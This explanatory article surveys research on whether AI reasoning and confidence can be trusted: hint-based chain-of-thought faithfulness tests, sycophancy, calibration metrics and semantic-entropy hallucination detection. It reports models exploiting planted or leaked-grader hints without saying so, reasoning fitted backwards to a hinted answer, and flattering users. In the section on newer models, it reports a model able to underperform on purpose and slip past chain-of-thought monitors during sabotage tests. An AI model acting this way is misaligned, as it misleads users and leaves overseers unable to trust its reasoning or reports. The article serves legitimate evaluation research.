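The cause of an answer is usually invisible, so researchers plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint is probably the reason, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is

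(switches in which the reasoning credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option).

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. In the prompt's worked examples, they arranged the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

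In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is faithful. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

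In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. With the five hints that consisted of added text, the models switched to the planted answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning credited the hint in 70% of the switches, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. So in roughly one run out of ten, a model gave the planted wrong answer without crediting the hint in its reasoning.

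Young scored the same switches with a second method, which first searched for telltale words and then passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Credited, by the judge | Credited, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
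| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

Nearly all of the relevant chains of thought mentioned the professor, but by the judge's stricter standard, only about half based their conclusion on the professor's opinion. A reader who sees an influence mentioned can't assume that the text accurately reflects how much it affected the answer.

Final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning before them. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the reason may just be that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

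### Newer models

Anthropic reported in the system cards for several later models that this test no longer worked, because the models hardly used the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on thirty models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* and found that every model still followed some hints, including wrong ones. The newer Claude models followed hints less than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

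OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, and these may have left out some mentions. That alone doesn't easily explain the decline, because the researcher saw only summaries for GPT-5 too. An automated system ran most of the experiments, and the researcher estimated about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

The models credited a hint less often when it was right than when it was wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researcher removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. Suppose a buyer tells an assistant that the pumps should cost about $40,000 a year to run, and the assistant returns a calculation that arrives at $40,000. The calculation may have been fitted to the buyer's estimate, and the buyer could mistake it for independent confirmation.

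The exact percentages are not very reliable, so it is safer to compare results within one experiment than between experiments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 75% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a different judge. The Redwood rerun also found R1 far more faithful than Anthropic had, but the result came close to Anthropic's when the researcher used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge.

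### What an omission proves

A model can leave out a hint without giving a false account of the rest. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness, since any short text must leave out most of a model's computation. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. When the models could generate more text, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful.

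Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation need not report everything. They require it to include all the causally important factors and to describe correctly how these led to the answer. Three of their examples show why the kind of omission matters:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by recalling what numbers near 36 and 60 add up to, but when asked, it described carrying digits as in school. The description is wrong about the model, yet it is a correct way to add, and anyone can use it to check the answer.
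- A model working out the perimeter of a triangle gives its longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one.
- A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. The derivation looks like evidence for the answer, although the model chose the steps to fit it.

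The third case is the dangerous one for decisions. A model that works backwards can produce an equally fluent derivation for a wrong hint.

The mismatch plausibly arises because many parts of a language model's network process the input at once within a single run, and several routes may lead to the same token, while a written explanation presents one route, step by step. Researchers can test whether a written step matters by deleting it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the researchers removed the line "144 = 12 × 12". A model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that calls such reasoning "performative".

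### Tasks too hard to do silently

The chain of thought is much more informative when a model needs the written steps to solve a problem. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the usual hints are trivial. A model can take in "the answer is A" in one run of the network, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. METR therefore used harder hints, such as a note that the answer equals the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

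The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant it had used the hint. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the hint or showed every major step of decoding it. Of the 21,272 runs in which the model could not have decoded the hint without writing out its reasoning, only three were plausibly unfaithful. Under the stricter rule that the reasoning must mention the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard hints.

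METR also had another model, o3, read the problem and the reasoning, but not the hint, and judge whether the solver had used a hint. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that relied on a hint and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. This accuracy is impressive, but most flags could still be wrong in practice if few answers rest on hints. If 100 answers out of 10,000 do, such a detector flags about 99 of them along with 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five is correct.

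Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* repeated a related experiment on 11 models from six families. When given simple hints, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that option with no hint. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. This smaller difference could reflect a tendency to reason openly, but the models may instead have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or didn't try. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

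Models differ in which tasks they can do without writing out their work. Most models in Dhoot's test needed to write out their work to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The task is easier than it looks, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. As models improve, they will presumably be able to do more without writing.

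The most recent evidence from a developer, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. These results come largely from tests with instructions to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but provide little evidence of how often it misleads ordinary users. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

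Astra reportedly also uses a looped architecture, which passes the model's internal state through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before it writes each token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

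The argument from hard tasks should reassure the buyer less than it seems to. An AI system may well need written steps to work out a total price over ten years with discounts and inflation, but it can lean towards the supplier that the buyer already prefers without writing any.

### When the conclusion follows the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answer to fit what the user seems to believe or want. It is a failure of reasoning because the conclusion changes with the user's opinion while the evidence stays the same.

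Some movement can be reasonable, because a user's opinion may itself be evidence. Suppose the documents give odds of 9 to 1 that supplier B is cheaper over the life of the contract, and the buyer thinks it is A. If buyers are right about such questions 60% of the time, whichever supplier is cheaper, the odds should fall to

9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6 to 1,

which still makes B the cheaper one with a probability of 86%. To justify switching to A, the buyer would have to be right more than 90% of the time. A buyer who merely asks "Are you sure?" has added no evidence at all.

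Researchers measure sycophancy by changing what the user says while keeping the facts fixed. They may have the user suggest a wrong answer, challenge a correct one, or submit the same essay once as their own work and once as someone else's. In another test, the model reads about one quarrel from each party's side, and the researchers count how often it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong.

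In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran several of these tests on GPT-5.4-mini under different standing instructions. In the pressure test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for an alternative or wrong answer.

| Instruction to the model | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
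| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The agreement figures include cases in which the model would have held the same view anyway, so the pressure test is the clearer measure. A single instruction changed the result of that test by 22 percentage points. However, the instruction was for the model to keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason, which is almost exactly the behavior that earns a good score on the test.

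Results also depend on the form of the pressure. In the Redwood rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed leaked grading code but hardly ever followed a user who politely suggested a wrong answer. That resistance to users' suggestions is good news for factual questions with one right answer. Its implications are less clear for a choice between suppliers, where a model can agree with the buyer without stating anything false.

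Users can make the problem worse by rewarding agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Naveed and Fain observed a similar preference when 200 people discussed policy questions with AI assistants and another 198 got feedback on emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Yet the explicitly sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

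### Effects on people's judgement

Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decisions, such as investing money or forecasting a share price. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

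Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that these conversations would push people further towards their initial leanings. Instead, the gap between the two camps shrank on average by 0.22 standard deviations compared with participants who had no conversation. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, but accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Even one-sided advice evidently contained facts and counterarguments that people had missed. But making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced the benefit until the gap was no longer distinguishable from that of people who received no advice.

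The results for personal conflicts are worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of this work compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged better without AI. The subject may also matter, because someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to be in the right, while most participants who forecast share prices had little at stake in their forecasts.

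Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their assistants in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails. They had about 50 people per assistant in each study, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence in their view. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the confidence was justified.

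A buyer can remove one source of sycophancy by asking for the comparison before revealing a preference. This won't help if the assistant's saved memories already contain that preference.

### What a persuasive explanation is worth

A fluent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is well supported. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 AI responses to decision problems, such as whether an approaching object was a ship. On a five-point scale, average ratings for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on the response were between 3.4 and 4.2, but openness about sources, assumptions and reasoning averaged only 2.43. The raters agreed poorly on every scale, so these averages are rough, and asking for a second reader's impression is not much of a safeguard.

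Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers that used chain of thought and found that about 22% relied on it as such a record for their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. They recommend testing the chain of thought for faithfulness before using it to explain a high-stakes decision, and reporting the result.

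A decision-maker without access to such tests can still use an explanation as a list of claims to check. If the buyer can confirm the prices from the price list and the pumps' similarity from the specifications, and price is what matters to the company, then the recommendation has support regardless of how the model reached it, and the explanation has saved the buyer the work of finding the argument.

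Checking the stated claims won't reveal what was left out. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge the choices a model makes while reasoning without leaving a gap in the logic. An assistant that leans towards supplier A might count A's longer warranty and omit supplier B's free installation. Every sentence would be true and every step would follow, so rereading the argument would not expose the slant. The buyer would need someone who doesn't know which supplier the company prefers to say what else a fair comparison should include.

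An explanation also doesn't reliably predict what the model will do when the facts change. If price was the reason for choosing A, the assistant should recommend B once it learns that A now charges $1,100. But it might still recommend A and say that the warranty is worth the extra $100.

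## Does the AI's confidence match its accuracy?

When an AI assistant answers that a certain pump will fit an existing pipe, its "confidence" can mean three different things:

- The probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Users rarely see this.
- A number the model states when someone asks, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number as text, like everything else it writes.
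- The certainty its wording conveys. "It will fit" sounds surer than "it should fit".

None of these directly tells the buyer how often answers like this one are right.

### Likely sentences and likely truths

A token's probability depends on wording as well as on facts. Suppose a model is asked where a supplier is based. It gives a total probability of 60% to answers that name Lyon, which is correct, and 40% to answers that name Paris. If it spreads the 60% evenly over four phrasings and puts all of the 40% on one, the most likely sentence is the false one, at 40% against 15% for each correct phrasing.

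Once the model has written that the supplier is in Paris, it may also give the next word, "France", a probability of almost 1, but that probability is not evidence that the supplier is in Paris. *What if AI Knew When to Say “I Don’t Know”?* (Seifried, 2026) makes the general point that a paragraph can consist of likely tokens and still be false as a whole.

Researchers can mostly avoid the wording problem. For a multiple-choice question, they compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. For an open question, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. But many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, so tests of recent models often rely on stated confidence scores.

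### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it is 90% sure of are correct. Take 100 answers, 70 of them right, and three assistants that give exactly these answers but state different confidence:

- "Flat" says 70% every time.
- "Sorted" says 90% for 60 of the answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right.
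- "Inflated" says 99% for the same 60 answers and 80% for the same 40.

The expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |p − a|,

where n is the number of answers in a group, N the total, p the group's average confidence and a the share that is right. For Inflated this is 0.6 · |0.99 − 0.90| + 0.4 · |0.80 − 0.40| ≈ 0.21. For Flat and Sorted it is zero.

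The Brier score is the average of (q − y)² over all answers, where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Flat's score is (70 · 0.3² + 30 · 0.7²)/100 = 0.21.

Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure whether an assistant is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which neither of the previous two numbers measures directly. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

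| Assistant | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Inflated | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a buyer tell right answers from wrong ones. A buyer with time to check 40 of the 100 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find about 12 of the 30 errors. With Sorted, the buyer would check the 40 low-confidence answers and find 24 errors.

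Inflated is badly calibrated, but it sorts the answers as well as Sorted does. A company that keeps a record of past answers could learn to read Inflated's 99% as 90% and its 80% as 40%. The corrected figures would match Sorted's, but no such correction would help with Flat.

Flat and Inflated have nearly the same Brier score despite their opposite faults. When all answers in a group have the same stated confidence, the score splits into two parts:

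Brier = Σ (n/N) · (p − a)² + Σ (n/N) · a(1 − a).

The first part comes from miscalibration, and the second comes from mixing right and wrong answers in the same group. Flat scores 0 + 0.21, and Inflated scores 0.07 + 0.15. One weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. In a wide group, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

### The numbers that recent models state

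ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

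ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is a lot to rest on two scores that agree to three decimal places, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The five models below the guesser are better evidence that the two qualities differ, since several of them had reasonable accuracy.

Results for other tasks are less encouraging. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. In one condition, the 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 83% were right, so about 21 wrong answers were presented as nearly certain. Reading "98%" as "about 82%" would correct for the gap, but every answer would then have almost the same number, much as with Flat. The confidence of Anthropic's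 Fable 5 varied more and was closer to its accuracy.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, was very well calibrated on a different task when it was most confident. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.12 across all confidence levels but only 0.008 when it chose the highest level. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar overall error, 0.13, but only 41% accuracy. Calibration on one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to calibration on another, so a company would have to test a model on questions like its own.

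The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model solved nine of the other 87.

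| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated chance of solving a conjecture was 62%, but it solved only 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The AUC was 0.714, so the model still tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it solved, which makes this a real example of the Inflated pattern. It solved 24% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest, and that difference would help a mathematician decide where to start.

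The AUC is a rough estimate because it is based on only nine successes. The request may also have inflated the model's probability estimates, since it called for a hundred problems above 50% whether or not the model would otherwise have rated that many so highly. A model's forecast of whether it will solve a problem is also different from its confidence in a finished answer.

### Does the wording match the number?

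Most users never ask for a numerical confidence estimate, so they have to judge the AI's confidence by its wording. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how assertive a text sounds and compared this with the model's certainty.

Fourteen coders rated the assertiveness of 800 texts from 0 (hesitant) to 10 (leaving no room for doubt). The texts came from five sources, including newspaper comments, online debates and scientific writing. A coder's ratings typically correlated at about 0.7 with the average, so people broadly agree on what sounds assertive. A version of GPT-4o trained to predict the ratings had less than half the squared error of earlier methods.

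GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true or false, explained each verdict and rated its uncertainty as a number. The researchers then used a separate set of statements to adjust these numbers to match the model's actual accuracy. "Internal certainty" here means the adjusted number, not a token probability. The rank correlation between internal certainty and the assertiveness of the explanations was 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the more certain verdict always has the more assertive explanation.

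Ghafouri and colleagues also had 467 Americans rate how assertive explanations sounded. The trained model's scores agreed fairly well with these ratings (a correlation of 0.59) but hardly tracked certainty (0.05). The 0.05 figure exaggerates the problem because two-thirds of the explanations were rewrites that the researchers had requested to sound more or less assertive, regardless of certainty. For the original explanations alone, the correlation with certainty was 0.14.

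An appendix describes the certainty score as the probability that the political statement is true, so the middle of the scale represents the greatest doubt. If the correlations use the score in this form, a firm and justified verdict of "false" would count as assertive but uncertain, and part of the measured gap between wording and certainty would be an artefact of the scoring. The finding that wording tracks certainty poorly is plausible, but the size of the gap is unclear.

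### What readers take from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how readers interpret the wording of a model's answers. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They calculated the model's own confidence from token probabilities, using the methods described above for multiple-choice and open questions.

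With ordinary explanations, people generally thought the answers more reliable than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. Readers may overestimate accuracy less in ordinary use, because the study chose questions across the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50–63% of them right, and people used to easier questions would expect more. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

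In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths, the shortest giving no reasons. People responded sensibly to the stated certainty, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, a difference that could be due to chance.

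Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the token probability was low. Readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely in these cases and were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but most did not know enough to find a better one. A buyer in that position could still ask someone with the relevant knowledge.

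These models are several generations old, and the results for matched wording came from selecting existing data, not from a new trial. Still, the remedy only requires a service to base its wording on a confidence figure it already has.

### How training damages calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, but later training can undo this. In one common method, people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

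*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. If "Lyon, 95% sure" scores higher than "Lyon, 60% sure" even when the model has weak grounds for the answer, training will raise the model's stated confidence. Two changes reduced the calibration error without much loss of performance. One trained the reward model on examples with explicit confidence scores, and the other adjusted the reward during training by comparing it with a running average.

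Human preferences are not the only cause. Developers also train models on problems that a program can mark, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, as do tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

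where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer that it can be surer about.

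This is not true of every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the model would earn y plus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0, than an answer it honestly rates as 50% likely to be correct, which earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average.

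Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs in two-thirds of the cases. They also tested it on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, ECE | Other sets, right | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
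| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA because the model became more accurate, which closed part of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. On the other datasets, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The Brier reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, but on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The retrained model also still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

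Token probabilities would not have been a good substitute. For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 on HotpotQA. The model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final one, so it assigns those tokens a high probability whether or not the answer is right.

### Ten steps at 95%

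A confidence that would be fine for one step of an agent's work can be far too high for the whole task. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and the result needs all ten, the chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

To reach 95% for the whole task, each step would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

Overconfidence accumulates in the same way. An agent that is 98% sure of each step would put its chance of completing all ten at 82%. If it actually gets each step right 82% of the time, its chance of completing all ten is 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of about this size, but on whole questions rather than individual steps, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly modest overconfidence at each step can grow.

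Real errors are rarely independent. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. Suppose an agent adds up the cost of ten parts from one price list, and there is a 5% chance that the whole list is out of date. Either all ten prices are right or all are wrong, so the total is right 95% of the time. The chance would fall to 50% only if no two errors ever occurred in the same task.

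Often one mistake leads to others. An agent that picks the wrong supplier in step two will look up the wrong prices in step three. The chance that every step is right is always

p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₀,

where p₁ is the accuracy of the first step and each later factor is the accuracy of a step when everything before it was right. What happens after a mistake doesn't enter into this product. Say an agent is right 98% of the time as long as it has made no mistake, and 70% of the time afterwards. Its average accuracy over ten steps is about 96%, from which one would calculate a 64% chance of ten right steps. The real chance is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. But when the agent does fail, it tends to make several mistakes, and the buyer may have more to put right than one wrong number.

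Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent corrects four out of five of its errors before they affect the next step, an error rate of 5% falls to 1%, and the chance of getting ten steps right rises to about 90%. This assumes that checking never makes a right step wrong and that the agent can recognise its mistakes, which is harder when the step and the check rely on the same wrong belief.

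## Can the model's own behaviour reveal a wrong answer?

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates. A reader could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the real one. Several methods of detecting hallucinations likewise repeat a question and measure how much the answer changes, so they don't need a source to check against.

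### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. For example, when they asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the correct answer, "KRAS G12C", and sometimes the incorrect "KRAS G12D".

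Counting different sentences would not work, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. The method therefore compares meanings, in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The software puts the same question to the model ten times, with a setting that lets the wording and content vary.
2. **Group.** A language model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both implications hold, the two answers go into the same group, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do for a question about the capital of France.
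3. **Compute.** Each group gets a probability p, and the semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p over the groups.

In the full version, p comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the ten answers, so it also works with services that don't provide token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

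Suppose a buyer asks how long a pump's warranty lasts. Seven answers say two years, two say three years and one says five. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten say two years, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. It is zero even if the warranty really lasts one year, so ten identical wrong answers look as reliable as ten identical right ones.

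Ten samples can also miss variation in a model's answers. If the model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will give its usual answer about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The grouping step can also go wrong. One test question was about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service. Some answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others as 1998. The software put them in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

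The method requires a lot of computation for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they generated six questions that the claim might answer, then three new answers to each question. At 18 new answers per claim, a report with 40 claims would need 720, plus the comparisons to group them. To reduce this computation, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the entropy.

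### How researchers score detectors

The usual measure of an alarm is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same measure as the AUC used for stated confidence. Here it gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half.

For example, two wrong answers have entropies of 0.80 and 0, and three right answers have entropies of 0.33, 0 and 0. These make six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The first wrong answer scores higher than all three right ones. The second ties with two of them and scores lower than the third. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (3 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6 ≈ 0.67. A buyer can't work out from the AUROC alone how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how common errors are.

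Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple mathematics. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports results for newer small models, which vary a lot by subject.

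| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | BioASQ (life sciences) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

All three models have their lowest score on the medical questions, where a detector would be most useful. Llama and Qwen answered fewer than a quarter of those questions correctly.

### Errors that don't change

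The main objection to sampling is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't meant for errors a model learned from false training data, or for systematic failures of reasoning. How useful sampling is in practice depends on how many errors are of these kinds.

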